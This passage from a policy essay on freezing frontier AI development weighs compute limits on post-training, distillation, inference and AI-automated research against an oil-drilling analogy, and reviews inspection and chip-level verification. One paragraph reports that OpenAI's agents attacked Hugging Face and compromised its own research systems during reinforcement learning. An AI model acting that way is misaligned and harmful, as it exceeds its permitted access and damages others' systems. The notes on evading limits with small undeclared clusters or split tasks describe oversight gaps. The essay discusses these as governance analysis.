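In practice the Commission would apply the one-third test only if a different company did the extra training. The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 is far stricter. It allows only a third of one percent more training, which at NT07 would have been equivalent to about nine metres. The invented model would exceed the limit about 150 times over.

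The percentage added also depends on what is measured. If NT07's recorded depth included the seawater above it, the crew added between 80 and 190 percent to the rock already drilled. Measuring added training raises a similar problem. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1 by further training its V3 model, said that training cost $294,000, about 5 percent of what it had reported spending on V3. But Scher and colleagues' rounded estimates of 3 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1 suggest an increase closer to a third, although the rounding makes that comparison very rough. A regulator using a one-third limit would want to know which figure to rely on.

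Even an exact count would not show how much better the model had become. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the Commission would probably treat all of them as one model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. In another analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

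The timing does not prove that post-training caused the acceleration, and reasoning models also use more computation for each answer. But it is hard to argue that an existing model is fixed, like a field with a known number of wells. If a freeze had stopped all new pretraining in mid-2024 and exempted post-training, OpenAI could still have built o1 from GPT-4o.

AI companies have paused different stages of training. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and compromised its own research systems. OpenAI was worried about what its models did during training. Agents practise acting on computer systems during reinforcement learning, so a rule covering only pretraining would not have addressed that danger.

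A complete ban on post-training would be too strict, because developers use post-training to correct faults in models that people already rely on. The draft treaty allows some post-training below its limits, and its technical body could allow more for approved purposes.

### A small model trained on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on answers generated by a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of the models, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and science tests.

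This took very little computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is an assumption, then one pass through them took

6 × (32 × 10^9 parameters) × (4 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations.

Several passes would still total less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. The draft's list of permitted training techniques would not apply either, since it covers only runs above that level.

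The AI Act's count is broader, since Recital 111 includes generating synthetic data along with pretraining and fine-tuning. But writing 800,000 answers also takes little compute by a large developer's standards. Most of the compute went into training the large model that wrote them, and if regulators added that to the total, almost any model distilled from a frontier system would be over the limit.

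A starting-date rule would cover distillation, because the small model is new. It would also cover many harmless models, such as one a hospital trains to sort its letters.

Allowing distillation leaves a bigger gap in a freeze meant to prevent misuse than in one meant to prevent loss of control. A small model that learns only from a larger one's answers will usually be no more capable than the larger one, so it does little to bring superintelligence closer. But it is cheaper to run, and anyone who has a copy can use it without the original developer's safeguards.

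### More computation per answer

A developer can often improve an existing model's results by letting it work longer, try several approaches or check its own answers. None of this changes the weights, so it is not training under the draft treaty.

Sometimes a change of settings is enough to improve a model's performance. OpenAI reported that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle-like games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long history so that it could continue working. The settings also made the model more efficient, so a limit on computation per answer would not have prevented the improvement.

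*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records disagreement over whether limits should count only pretraining or also post-training and use. Counting all use would be impractical because a popular chatbot could cross the limit by answering millions of easy questions. A limit on the computation spent on any one task would be more sensible, though users could evade it by splitting a large task into smaller ones.

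A rule based on capability is also hard to apply, because a model may fail a dangerous task when testers give it ten minutes and succeed when they give it a week. Regulators would have to say how much computation testers should allow, and then either prevent users from using more or expect that users will get better results than the testers did.

Oil companies can also get more out of a well by managing it better, and the Order let them. But a well cannot produce more oil than its reservoir holds. It is much less clear how much an existing model can improve with more computation, and the model's answers can become training data for the next one.

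### Deployed models that do AI research

Because using a model is not training, the first two kinds of rule would let companies use their released models to design better ones. When the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in 2023, this exemption hardly mattered. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post under that title, estimated how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

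| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents were best at monitoring training runs, with a 79 percent success rate, and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users, with 25 percent. A freeze would leave few large runs to monitor, removing some of the work the agents do best. OpenAI had also reported in September that planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

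Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, uses a different measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, and Claude models rated how far AI had automated them. Claude led about 26 percent of the work by August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. One weakness of the measure is that Claude models were rating Claude's own work.

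Neither company's percentage shows how much faster research is going. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarises the study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

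Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would fall below their limit in about two years. If research on training methods went twice as fast, the computation needed would fall ninefold each year, and the model would be below the limit in about one year. This is only an illustration, because METR did not measure training efficiency and a freeze would slow research by stopping large experiments. But the limit would have to be lowered faster if deployed models were helping companies get round it.

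A capability rule could cover research ability directly, though companies and evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether it has passed a threshold near two is open to dispute.

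The remaining option is to restrict what companies may do with the models they already have. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a mild example. A broader ban would be hard to apply because programmers use the same tools to build ordinary products, and much of the code is used for both research and products.

### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are easier to find than most computer activity because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 leading chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be really difficult to find. Their draft would require companies to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100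 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into declared facilities.

Like a rig seen by satellite, a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers, so the draft relies on inspectors inside the building. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or have the operator declare its jobs and rerun some of them to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because with 2025 methods, training a model needed far more bandwidth than running one.

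These methods work best against large pretraining runs. They work less well against reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers for the training process to score, which looks like ordinary use. Small clusters are another gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit for a new model. At that speed, a group using undeclared chips could pass 10^23, the limit for post-training, in about 73 days, provided the model fitted in the chips' memory.

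The checks would come much earlier than in the oil case. Ghana did not acknowledge that NT07 had been only partly drilled until almost a year after the crew finished it. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the judges had required something similar, Tullow would have needed approval from someone other than Ghana before returning to NT07.

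Other proposals would build the checks into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent runs above a set size by controlling the chip supply or the hardware itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hardware to report its use directly to an international agency as well as to its custodian, so that the agency would not depend on the company's disclosures. Hardware that could withstand a determined government does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing it would take two to five years and propose using inspectors in the meantime.

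Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to check how companies use the models they already have. In August 2025 they thought existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic now cast doubt on that view. They also proposed enforcing their ban on dangerous research partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews would reveal less if AI agents did more of the research.

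The companies keep records that inspectors could use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. Each week its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts, and people review around 50 of the most urgent. Inspectors could search the same records for banned research, but they would need other AI systems to do most of the reading.

For now the public depends mainly on what companies report about themselves. These reports can be useful, and OpenAI volunteered the evidence that its restrictions on Astra had moved computation to other models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) found that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this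 factor of 2 overall".

METR could see the difference because Anthropic had given it the private report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. This is better than Côte d'Ivoire's position in 2015, when Ghana held the drilling reports and no outsider had read them. Still, METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic's plan to bring in more outside evaluators is also voluntary. An inspector enforcing a freeze would need a right to see the records without the developer's consent.
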